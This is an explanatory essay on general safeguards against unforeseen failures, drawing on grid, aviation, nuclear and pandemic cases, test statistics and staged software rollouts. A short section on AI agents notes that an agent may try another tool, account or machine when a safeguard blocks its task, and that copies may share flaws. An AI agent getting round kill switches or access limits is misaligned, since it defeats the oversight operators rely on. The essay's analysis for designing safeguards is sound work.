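# Preparing for failures nobody has anticipated: which general safeguards work, and which carry over to AI agents

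## What an unanticipated failure is, and how one can prepare for it

An unanticipated failure is one that unfolds in a way that was not on any list the people responsible were using. Power companies, hospitals, airlines, banks and software firms keep many such lists (risk registers, emergency checklists, test plans), and they can build a specific defence for each entry, such as sprinklers for fire. For everything else they rely on general safeguards, which are meant to limit harm whatever its cause.

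The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal was a failure of this kind. Just before 12:33, generators in the province of Granada disconnected from the grid. Nineteen seconds later a larger group disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that more followed across five provinces. Generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them raised it, and the higher voltage caused more generators to disconnect. Within 24 seconds of the first loss, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected and all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. This timeline comes from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the report of an investigation set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

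Spain's grid had an automatic defence called load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation falls short. It activated but could not stop the collapse, because voltage was too high and disconnecting customers leaves lines lightly loaded, which raises voltage further. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but operators had to switch them on by hand. About 58 percent of that capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that its defence systems had worked as planned and that they cannot isolate an incident like this one. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind, though the technology to prevent a repetition already exists.

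### Regular, irregular and unexampled threats

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorts threats into three categories by how predictable they are, how badly they can disrupt a system, and whether they arise inside or outside it. *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (Paries and Somvang, 2017), a review for Sweden's nuclear regulator, summarises these categories. Regular threats occur often enough for an organisation to work out a standard response. Irregular threats are each improbable, but there are too many to prepare for individually, so the response has to include improvisation. An example is Apollo 13, the Moon mission that nearly lost its crew in 1970. Unexampled events are outside the collective experience of the people who must respond, so those people need a new picture of the situation before they can act sensibly. Westrum's example is the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center.

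Regular threats can be listed in advance, so unanticipated failures come from irregular and unexampled ones. The Iberian blackout looks more irregular than unexampled. Engineers knew about cascades and high voltage, and had bought reactors to limit the voltage, but their plans did not cover both problems happening together at that speed.

Paries and Somvang cite a 2005 NASA report based on voluntary reports to an aviation safety database. Flight crews had handled over 86 percent of "textbook" emergencies well, meaning those with a checklist, but only about 7 percent of the others. Paries and Somvang conclude that disruption depends far more on whether the threat was anticipated than on how severe it is. The gap is very wide, but it does not fully support that conclusion, because emergencies without a checklist may also be harder, and crews choose what to report.

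Fixing known failures does not eliminate unknown ones, which become a larger share of those that remain. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay by the risk analyst Epstein, builds on an observation by the software engineer Herb Hecht. In well-tested software, rarely executed code fails more often than frequently executed code, because testing has already removed the common faults. Rare conditions account for most of the remaining failures, and these have worse consequences. Epstein believes, without offering data, that the same holds for nuclear plants and other carefully run facilities. If so, when such a plant does start to fail, its staff will probably have no procedure for it. In Hecht's data, every program that failed under a combination of three rare events had also failed, perhaps less severely, under two, and three-quarters of those that failed under two had failed under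 one. This is encouraging because somebody could have noticed the milder failures.

### Failures that someone foresaw

A failure counts as unanticipated if it was not on the working list, whether nobody had thought of it or someone had raised it and others set it aside. Either way, the staff on duty have no plan for it and must rely on the same general safeguards. The remedy afterwards is different, because an organisation that ignored a warning needs to change how it treats warnings, and better emergency equipment will not do that.

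The tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 is the standard example of an unanticipated failure. A former director of the plant said that a tsunami "never crossed my mind". Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, contrasts that remark with the record. The original design allowed for a wave of 10.5 feet, and the actual wave was between 30 and 46 feet high. An engineering group had issued a warning in 2002, and a member of parliament had raised the tsunami standard with the plant's owner, Tepco, at least 20 times in 2003. In 2006, a seismologist had resigned from a safety board because such risks were being neglected.

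People mistake a failure that somebody foresaw but dismissed for an unforeseen one for several reasons. One is liability. Owners "cry 'unique' when they can", Perrow wrote in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), because nobody can blame them for a freak event. Another is a long record without the failure. In August 2023 the system that processes flight plans for British air traffic control shut itself down over one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two points connected with its route, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, share the code DVL, and the software calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. The operator, NATS, and its supplier both maintained that safety checks could not reasonably have identified this case in advance, and NATS pointed to more than 15 million flight plans processed without it. Yet the Civil Aviation Authority's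 *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) records that the design document required the software to handle duplicate codes. The supplier's programmers missed the requirement, and the tests did not reveal the omission.

Warnings also get lost among other warnings. Before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, an engineer at another utility had described how such an accident would unfold, and operators at a plant in Ohio had made the same mistake that later worsened the accident. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo urging that all plants be told, but nineteen months later it had still not gone out. The American regulator was receiving some 2,000 reports of significant events a year and had no reasonable way to analyse them. Perrow argues that the manufacturer's memo stands out only because the accident followed.

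Hindsight can therefore also mislead in the other direction, by making an obscure memo look like a clear warning. Perrow himself had trouble separating unpredictable accidents from those that people had been warned about. His article *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents*, from late 2011, still counted Fukushima among the unpredictable disasters that complex systems produce. A year later, after Tepco had admitted to ignoring warnings, Perrow (2012) concluded in *Getting to Catastrophe* that it was not one of them. That essay did not reclassify Three Mile Island, although warnings had preceded it too. Perrow distinguished the two accidents by conduct. In his view, the manufacturer's staff had done their jobs, while Tepco "did not play safe". It would be more useful for an investigator to ask whether a specific warning reached someone with the power to act on it, and what that person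 did next.

### New causes, familiar effects

General safeguards rest on the idea that a new cause can have familiar effects. A ship can sink in more ways than anyone will list, but every sinking puts people in the water, so a lifeboat is worth carrying. The example comes from the safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), who point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that one can often soften the consequences of an accident without a complete list of its causes. In a computer system, the equivalent effects are a function that stops working, spending that grows out of control, or an account that opens files it has never opened before. People can detect, limit or reverse each of these before they know why it happened.

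In the air traffic failure, nobody on duty knew about the duplicate codes, and the engineers needed more than four hours and the manufacturer's help to find the fault. But it was plain that staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 in a busy period. Controllers could act on that without knowing the cause. They had departures limited, first to 360 flights an hour and eventually to 30, and the Civil Aviation Authority's panel found no report of a safety incident resulting directly from the failure. The failure still affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

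The same case shows how the idea can fail. NATS had a backup system in a separate room with its own power supply, but it ran the same software. It received the same flight plan, reached the same impossible answer and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan had first arrived. This is called a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. The Iberian blackout exposed a different weakness. A safeguard that works for many causes still depends on a guess about their effects, and that guess can be wrong. Load shedding, for example, works whatever has caused a shortage of power, but it is designed on the assumption that the effect will be a shortage.

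### Wildavsky, Perrow and Woods

Three thinkers have shaped the debate on how to prepare for what nobody can predict, and they do not agree.

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent harm, with resilience, which means learning from harm and recovering once it occurs. In an Econlib article, he and Adam Wildavsky write that anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be and how probable it is, and having a remedy that works without making things worse. They consider these demands "large, often impossibly so". Resilience requires resources that suit many purposes, such as knowledge, wealth, communications and organisational capacity. In practice, this means keeping some resources in reserve for unexpected hazards instead of spending everything on known ones. In *Searching for Safety*, Aaron Wildavsky grants that society should sometimes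 prevent large-scale harm, but he thinks resilience is usually the better strategy. His argument is weakest when the first failure is fatal, because resilience depends on surviving to learn from it.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, was more pessimistic. He argued that in a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling, small failures will sooner or later combine and bring the system down, even if everyone tries hard to be safe. He called this a normal accident. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways that designers didn't expect and operators can't follow. Tight coupling means that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others because there is no slack. Perrow recommended dividing systems into modules, so that a failure in one stays there, and giving up potentially catastrophic systems that can't be divided. He also distrusted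 added protection. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Dulac and colleagues accept much of this but reject the conclusion. They think Perrow treated redundancy (adding backups) as the only engineering answer and overlooked ways to simplify a system. His forecasts also fit his theory less well than they first appear to. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Two occurred over the next three decades, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and he blamed both on bad management.

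Like Perrow, David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, assumes that surprise is unavoidable, but he draws a more hopeful conclusion. *Resilience is a Verb* defines adaptive capacity as a system's readiness to change how it works (its plans, models and processes) when events stop fitting them. Woods distinguishes this from robustness, which is the ability to handle disruptions that somebody has already modelled well. A system can be reliable for years and still break at the first event outside its model. Adaptive capacity has to exist before the surprise, so it costs money in quiet times, and Woods describes how organisations justify not paying for it by arguing that surprises are rare, that prevention keeps improving, and that failures happen because someone broke the rules.

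Wildavsky and Perrow disagree most about whether to build dangerous systems at all. Wildavsky saw risk-taking as the source of the knowledge and wealth that later make people safe, while Perrow would have closed nuclear plants. Perrow and Woods disagree about how much operators can help. Perrow thought a normal accident is incomprehensible while it is happening, so operators' intervention is often irrelevant. Woods thinks messy systems keep running in large part because people can improvise. Which of them is right in a given case probably depends on how much time operators have. The British controllers had hours to adapt, while the Spanish grid operators had seconds.

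Lists of anticipated failures are still useful. Yu, Schoon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward General Principles for Resilience Engineering*, treat the study of resilience as a complement to risk analysis. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of resilience engineering* (2015) names four abilities to cultivate: monitoring, responding, learning and anticipating. It also concedes that good measures of resilience are lacking.

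### Five general safeguards

Five safeguards recur across industries. One is the staged rollout, which releases a change to a small share of users, machines or tasks first and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. This applies Perrow's idea of loose coupling to how changes are released.

Anomaly monitoring watches for departures from normal behaviour, as opposed to signs of a known fault.

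A kill switch is any mechanism that quickly halts all or part of a system on demand. It helps only if the system has a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm once stopped. A car can be parked, for example, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state. If rollback cannot erase an action, a compensating action such as a refund may offset it. An action is irreversible if neither method can remove its effect.

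A drill rehearses the response to a failure on paper, in a simulator or on the live system. It takes place before a failure and helps during one, when people have to use the other four safeguards under pressure.

Whether they succeed depends heavily on response time, which runs from the first harmful action until the harm stops. It includes the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the harm.

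### What changes with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task, with little or no human approval of each step. It might edit a company's code, answer its customers or pay its invoices. Agents run on ordinary computer systems, so all five safeguards are available in principle, but four features of agents may stop them from working.

An AI agent can complete many actions while a person is still reading the first alert, so a human decision can come too late, as it did with Spain's hand-switched reactors. Some of the agent's actions are also irreversible. A deleted file may have a backup, but nobody can recall a secret that an agent has published.

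Agents also run as many parallel copies. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so a situation that misleads one may mislead all of them at once. A second copy set to check the first may therefore be no more independent than the NATS backup was.

The last feature has no counterpart in the power grid or the flight-plan system, which do not search for a way past whatever blocks them. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from finding another route when the first one fails, so if a safeguard blocks its task, it may try a different tool, account or machine. A kill switch or an access limit that has worked against passive faults for years has not yet been tested against such attempts.

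## What evidence shows that a safeguard works on unforeseen failures

Someone has to choose the failure used to test a safeguard, so no test can directly use a failure that nobody has thought of. A bank can practise every month for the loss of a data centre and still not know how it would cope with a fault that none of its staff has imagined.

Any claim that a safeguard will work on an unforeseen failure is an inference from known failures or past surprises. The inference is good if the new failure resembles the old ones in the ways that affect whether the safeguard works. For example, a backup restores a deleted file whatever deleted it, so a successful test with one cause of deletion is fair evidence about many others, but poor evidence about a fault that also damages the backup.

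Five kinds of evidence are in common use. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A written plan | Somebody has assigned roles and listed resources | Whether any of it would work |
| An installed mechanism | The switch, backup or spare exists | Whether it works, and whether staff could use it in time |
| A scheduled test | The safeguard works on one chosen failure, with staff ready for it | Other failures, and staff who are not ready |
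| A test whose content the responders did not know | Staff can work out what is wrong and respond | Failures that the tester did not think of either |
| A record of use in real surprises | The safeguard has worked on failures that nobody chose | How often it will work, because cases are few and records are biased |

This order ranks kinds of evidence and ignores quantity. A hundred demanding tests can be worth more than one lucky escape.

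### Plans and equipment

The sociologist Lee Clarke went to Alaska to study emergency plans after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he recalls that the town of Valdez, where the Alaskan oil pipeline ends, had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry had spill plans and claimed it could handle a spill of 8.4 million gallons. For a spill of 4,000 barrels, its planners expected 400 to evaporate or weather away, skimmers to collect 1,000, and another 1,000 to disperse. Crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 barrels that reached the shore, leaving 100 barrels, or 2.5 percent of the spill. Clarke wrote during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill that nobody had ever recovered even 20 percent of a spill on open water.

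Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". They promise more than the organisation can deliver and serve mainly to reassure outsiders. The Alaskan planners based their assumptions on what works for a small spill in sheltered water and applied them almost unchanged to a huge spill at sea. Guillén's (2001) review of Clarke's book *Mission Improbable* describes electricity companies doing the same when they modelled their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters. In both cases the planners reasoned from familiar failures to an unfamiliar one without checking that the two were alike.

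The book covers about a dozen cases, including the US Postal Service's plan for running the mail after a nuclear war. They show that a plan can be detailed, officially approved and useless, but a dozen cases are not enough to tell how common such plans are. Guillén finds Clarke undecided on whether fantasy documents merely do nothing or add to the danger by making people less vigilant. Guillén suspects that they add to it. Clarke also describes disasters that realistic plans made less severe. A reader can often tell a realistic plan from a fantasy document by checking where its numbers come from. For example, a claim that service can be restored in two hours has some basis if somebody has restored it and timed the work.

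Installed equipment is better evidence than a plan, but its presence doesn't show that it will help in a failure. Operators in Spain did not have time to switch on reactors that were already installed, and the NATS backup failed along with the main system. Idle equipment can also break without anyone noticing, so plant operators test shutdown devices at fixed intervals.

### What a clean test record is worth

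A kill switch that has worked in all 30 of its tests may still have a failure rate well above zero. If it fails a fraction *p* of the time, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent, and lower for any higher failure rate. An engineer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the switch fails less than about 10 percent of the time.

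After *n* tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure to support a claim that the rate is at most 1 percent, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is at most 0.1 percent.

The rule holds only if the tests are independent, resemble real use, and would reveal a failure if one occurred. The engineer learns little about a busy Monday by running the same script 30 times on a quiet Sunday. The bound also applies only to the kind of failure tested. A switch that has stopped a runaway program 30 times may not stop one that has copied itself to another machine.

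Above all, the rule assumes that the system stays the same. A new software version, a larger load, a different team or even a repair can make the old tests irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The count of clean tests should restart from zero after any change, unless someone can show that the change left the safeguard untouched.

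### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini were mainly concerned with systems whose failure could kill many people. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

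Now suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for *t₀* hours without a failure. On Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, the probability that it will run for a further *t* hours without one is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

If *t* equals *t₀*, the probability is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give only even odds of another thousand. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

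Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers did this. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later testing finds rarer ones, and removing each of those helps less. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

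An observer who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons and found each of them too weak on its own:

- A development method with a good record helps a little. If it has succeeded in all of *n* projects, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92 percent.
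- Two versions of a program, written by separate teams, are more reliable than one. The gain is smaller than it would be if they failed independently, because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the other. This is a common-cause failure even without shared code.
- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

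Combining these kinds of evidence justifies more confidence, but in their view not nearly enough for the strictest requirements.

Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by the argument but objected to how others had used it. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, but supporters often cited them as having set a fixed one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Faster computers had meanwhile made much longer simulated tests practical. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the simulation and the program that checks the results can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that uncertainty about design faults exists whether or not anyone expresses it as a number, in reply to some engineers they respected who thought it pointless to put probabilities on such faults.

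Testing ordinary safeguards is still useful despite this argument. A few hundred realistic tests can support the claim that a kill switch works 99 times out of 100, and a switch that reliable is well worth having. But according to the argument, a clean test record can't show that a safeguard will never fail.

### Tests that surprise the responders

Staff who know what a test contains can study the relevant procedure beforehand. Experiments with airline pilots, described in a later section, suggest that even familiar emergencies are harder to handle when they come unannounced.

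A secret test also comes closer to an unanticipated failure than a scheduled one does, because the failure surprises the responders. It is still limited to failures the tester can imagine, so the choice of tester matters. Someone from another department or company will think of different failures than the safeguard's designers would.

An organisation can also test its monitoring on past incidents. It designs the monitoring using incidents up to a certain date, then replays later ones that the designers have not seen. Nobody invented those failures for the test, so they don't reflect the tester's habits of thought. The method works best for automatic safeguards, because people tend to remember recent incidents.

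### Estimating how many failures will be new

Before judging how well general safeguards work, an organisation can estimate how often it will need them. Suppose it has recorded 40 incidents and sorted them by type. Twenty-four types occurred once, five occurred twice and two occurred three times. To estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new type, the Good–Turing method divides the number of types seen once by the total number of incidents, which gives 24 / 40, or 60 percent. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

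It works because the next incident should be about as likely to be new to the organisation as the last one was. If the 40 incidents had happened in a random order, the last would have been new only if its type occurs nowhere else in the log. That is true of 24 of the 40, so the chance that the last incident was new is 60 percent, and the chance for the next one should be about the same.

In this example, specific defences against all 31 known types would cover only about 40 percent of future incidents. General safeguards would have to deal with the rest. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 incidents, and the true figure could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower.

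The result also depends on how finely people sort the incidents. Almost nothing will look new if they file every outage under "outage", and everything will if they treat each incident as unique. A useful rule is to count two incidents as the same type when the same specific defence would have stopped both. The estimate doesn't show how soon the next incident will come or how severe it will be. Like the rule of three, it fails when the system changes, because the log covers only the old system. A company that replaces its customer service staff with AI agents cannot use its old complaints log to estimate how many of the agents' failures will be new.

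### Why incident records mislead

A record of real surprises is the best kind of evidence, but it is usually small. If a safeguard has contained five surprises out of five, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is still about 45 percent. (The rule of three is too crude for so few cases, so this figure comes from the full calculation.)

Records are also biased. If a staged rollout stops a faulty update at 1 percent of users, there may be no outage, and then nobody files a report. The log therefore overrepresents faults that got past the safeguard, which makes the safeguard look worse than it is. A company that chooses which incidents to describe will prefer the ones where the safeguard worked, which overstates how well it works. An organization can correct both biases by recording every time a safeguard was activated, or should have been, whatever the outcome.

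Hindsight also distorts the record. Investigators who already know the cause may classify a real surprise as a foreseeable mistake and recommend one more specific defence. The log then contains fewer unanticipated failures than the staff faced. Investigators can reduce this distortion by establishing what the people on duty knew at each moment and judging their response on that basis.

The hardest bias to remove is that well-prepared organisations also tend to be richer and better run, and to employ more skilled people. If they come through a crisis well, their preparations may be only a small part of the reason. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to examine this problem, because nearly every country faced the same threat and their preparations had just been graded.

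### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index appeared in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. Two US organizations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on wider conditions such as the quality of government. The United States came first, with 83.5. Governments already listed pandemics as a risk, so COVID-19 was only partly a surprise, but it tested general preparedness on a very large scale.

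Early results showed that the index predicted outcomes poorly. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, expected countries with high scores to detect their first case sooner and have fewer deaths. The time to detection depended mainly on how likely infected travellers were to arrive from China. Deaths per million up to July 2020 were somewhat higher in countries with high scores (a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). After adjustment for other differences between countries, the score had no significant link with deaths. The share of people aged 65 or over did, and each additional percentage point went with a death rate about 10 percent higher. The World Health Organization's assessment, the Joint External Evaluation, predicted deaths no better.

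Other researchers repeated the exercise with mixed results. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, reviewed 20 studies, of which 12 examined deaths. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three linked them to fewer, and three found no significant link. (One study counts twice because the relation reversed during the pandemic.)

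Defenders of the index replied that the early comparisons were unfair, partly because of their timing. Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that, across the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom, the correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

Another problem was that countries with good laboratories and records find more of their COVID-19 deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that, in the reported figures for the first 300 days of each country's epidemic, a preparedness score 10 percent higher was associated with a death rate about 3 percent higher. After corrections for missing data and age, the same difference in score was associated with a death rate about 10 percent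 lower, though that result was only just statistically significant.

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed case for the index, using data from 183 countries. They used excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which depend less on how well a country diagnoses COVID-19 than reported COVID-19 deaths do. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if COVID-19 had killed people of each age at the American rate. This adjustment for age changed the correlation with the index from 0.11 to −0.39. The ratio averaged 1.79 worldwide, and among countries of similar income it was 0.21 lower for each additional 5 points on the index.

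The study is less reassuring because its result depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. The link between the overall score and deaths appeared with estimates from one research institute's model, but disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They attribute this to the latter two sets of estimates relying more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths, which would bring back the counting problem.

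The parts of the index also differed in how strongly they correlated with the death ratio. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60. Having a national emergency plan had one of −0.23, but that link was too weak to distinguish from chance after adjustment for income. Exercising response plans had a correlation of −0.12, also too weak to distinguish from chance. This doesn't prove that exercises are useless, because the index relies on public information, which reveals little about how demanding an exercise was. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, though they published the results that count against it.

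Geography explains some of the disagreement. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, analyzed 47 islands separately from 142 other countries and territories. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 193 elsewhere. Index scores had no meaningful relationship with deaths on islands, probably because islands could close their borders. Elsewhere, higher scores predicted fewer deaths, even after adjustment for income and corruption. For a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000, a score 10 points higher would predict about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000.

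A comparison between countries can always miss some difference between them. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, reduced this problem by following 191 countries over time and comparing how their results changed. They concluded that progress on the index had made health systems more resilient. Boyd and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that higher scores prevented declines in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022. Keeping a routine service going is a real benefit, but it is a different outcome from limiting deaths from a new disease.

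The most recent of these studies, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), examines whether the scores measure preparation or wealth, using data on 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Among advanced economies alone, and among emerging ones alone, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's broader capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a moderate effect hard to detect, so preparation may still have helped.

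Together, the later studies make it unlikely that preparation was useless or harmful. They support the claim that capable governments lost fewer people and also tended to score well on the index, which is weaker than what the index's defenders claim. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the plans and exercises from the effect of the governments behind them. The same doubt applies when a company passes a preparedness audit and then survives a crisis. A fairer test would compare it with companies of similar size and wealth that had prepared less.

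### The case-study problem

Much of the research on how organisations handle surprises has no comparison group. This is a common criticism of resilience engineering, which Woods helped to found, and of high-reliability research, which studies organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Researchers who visit a successful organisation can describe its habits in detail, but they cannot tell which habits caused the success unless they also look for organisations that had the same habits and failed.

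Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson (2015), in *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety*, reviewed 61 journal papers on resilience. They classed 20 as conceptual and 41, including case studies, as empirical. They also report a complaint by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins and others that resilience engineering adds little to what high-reliability research had already found. Other researchers have defended resilience engineering as new and useful.

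People in the field accept part of the criticism. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Engineering*, review the field's first 20 years and write that most of the research rests on specific case studies and looks back at past events, even though the field recommends looking ahead. They want firmer evidence that the measures the field suggests to managers improve the work itself. Erik Hollnagel, who proposed the four abilities that the Lloyd's Register Foundation recommended, said that they came from practical reasoning and not from data.

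Herrera and colleagues defend the field by citing its influence on aviation and on health policy, including documents from the World Health Organization and the European Union. They also cite larger healthcare projects designed to go beyond single cases, and report that health workers in Norway and Sweden have responded well to the resulting tools. The larger projects answer the criticism better than the policy documents do. Official approval is weak evidence that a method works, since Alaska's failed oil spill plans had also been approved.

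Case studies are still useful, because serious surprises are too rare, and too dangerous to stage, for large trials, and because a single well-documented case can disprove a general claim. The NATS failure shows that a physically separate backup is not always independent. Showing that a safeguard usually works takes many more cases, including the ones in which it failed.

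## Releasing changes in stages

Software that has passed all its tests can still fail in real use, because no test environment matches the real one in size, hardware and workload. A staged rollout releases the change to a small group first, so that the first hours or days of real use serve as one more test. Its planners must choose the first group, how long to wait, what to measure, and the rule for widening or withdrawing the release.

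### Planning a rollout

The first group to get a change should be small and able to tolerate a fault, but it should also resemble the people who will get the change later. These aims conflict. A company's own staff will put up with a crash, but they don't use the product as customers do. So a careful plan starts with staff or volunteers and then moves to a sample of ordinary customers. According to *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), Microsoft's cloud computing service, Azure, releases changes to three trial environments, then a lightly used region, a busier one, half of the paired regions and finally the other half.

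The wait between stages has to be long enough for the slowest fault worth catching to show up. A bad line of code may crash a machine within minutes, while a program that fails to release memory may run for hours before it stops. A fault in a monthly billing run can take a month to appear.

Engineers often call the first group a canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. They compare it over the same hours with users or machines that have not received the change. If errors rise in both groups, the change is probably not the cause. SiliconANGLE (2018) describes Kayenta, a tool that automates the comparison. Engineers pick measures such as error rates and memory use, and the tool combines them into one score for the new version.

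The rule should state which results justify widening the release, which justify withdrawing it, and who may overrule the decision. A cautious rule is to withdraw the change whenever the two groups differ and nobody can explain why. It is best to write the rule before the rollout starts, because afterwards the people involved will want to finish the release.

Staff can release a change in stages without knowing what might be wrong with it. If machines with the new version crash twice as often as the others, staff can withdraw that version first and look for the cause later. Until the release widens, even a fault that nobody notices affects only the first group. To notice a fault, though, staff still have to guess what to measure. Comparing crash rates won't reveal that a program is sending bills to the wrong address.

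### How long the first group has to run

Suppose a fault occurs at random, once in every *N* actions on average. By the rule of three from the previous section, the first group must take about 3*N* actions to have a 95 percent chance of encountering it.

A service that handles a million actions a day might send 1 percent of them, or 10,000, through a new version. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 actions then has a 63 percent chance of appearing on the first day and a 95 percent chance of appearing within three days. Over those three days it would occur three times on average, compared with about 300 times if the company had released the change to everyone at once.

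A fault can appear without anyone noticing. If it produces an error that never happens otherwise, one occurrence may be enough to reveal it. But if it looks like an error that already happens once in 1,000 actions, the first group would have about 11 errors a day instead of 10, and nobody would notice the difference. After 40 days, the group would have about 440 errors instead of 400, a gap of only twice the usual random variation. With 10 percent of the traffic, collecting the same evidence would take four days, which is a good reason to widen a release in several steps.

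The formula also assumes that every action is equally likely to trigger the fault. Some faults don't behave like that:

- A fault that appears only on 29 February stays hidden through any number of actions in June.
- A fault that appears only under full load may never show up in 1 percent of the traffic.
- If only five customers in a million have the setting that triggers a fault, a random 1 percent of customers has about a 5 percent chance of including any of them. Waiting longer with the same group does not help.

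Engineers can set a test machine's clock forward, generate artificial traffic, or add unusual customers to the first group. Each remedy works only if somebody has already thought of the date, load or customer.

### Microsoft's results with Gandalf

Microsoft makes more than 300 changes a day to Azure, often several on the same machines, so it can be hard to tell which change caused a fault. To find out, it built a system called Gandalf, which uses the past 30 days of data to forecast how often each kind of error should occur and flags large departures from the forecast. Gandalf then looks for a change that reached the affected machines shortly before the errors began, and discounts changes that arrived afterwards. If the damage looks serious enough, it stops the rollout and sends the evidence to the engineers responsible.

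Gandalf runs two checks. The faster one covers the hour before and after each change and takes about five minutes to produce a decision. The slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours. Most catastrophic faults in Azure appeared within the first hour, but one update to network software caused crashes 24 to 72 hours after it arrived, because the installation script did not account for one version of the hardware.

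Li and colleagues report that over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on the same machines as customers' programs. About 92 percent of its alarms there were correct. The paper also reports 100 percent recall, meaning that no bad change caused a major outage, though smaller faults may have got through. Of the suspicious changes Gandalf stopped, 99.2 percent were still in the trial environments.

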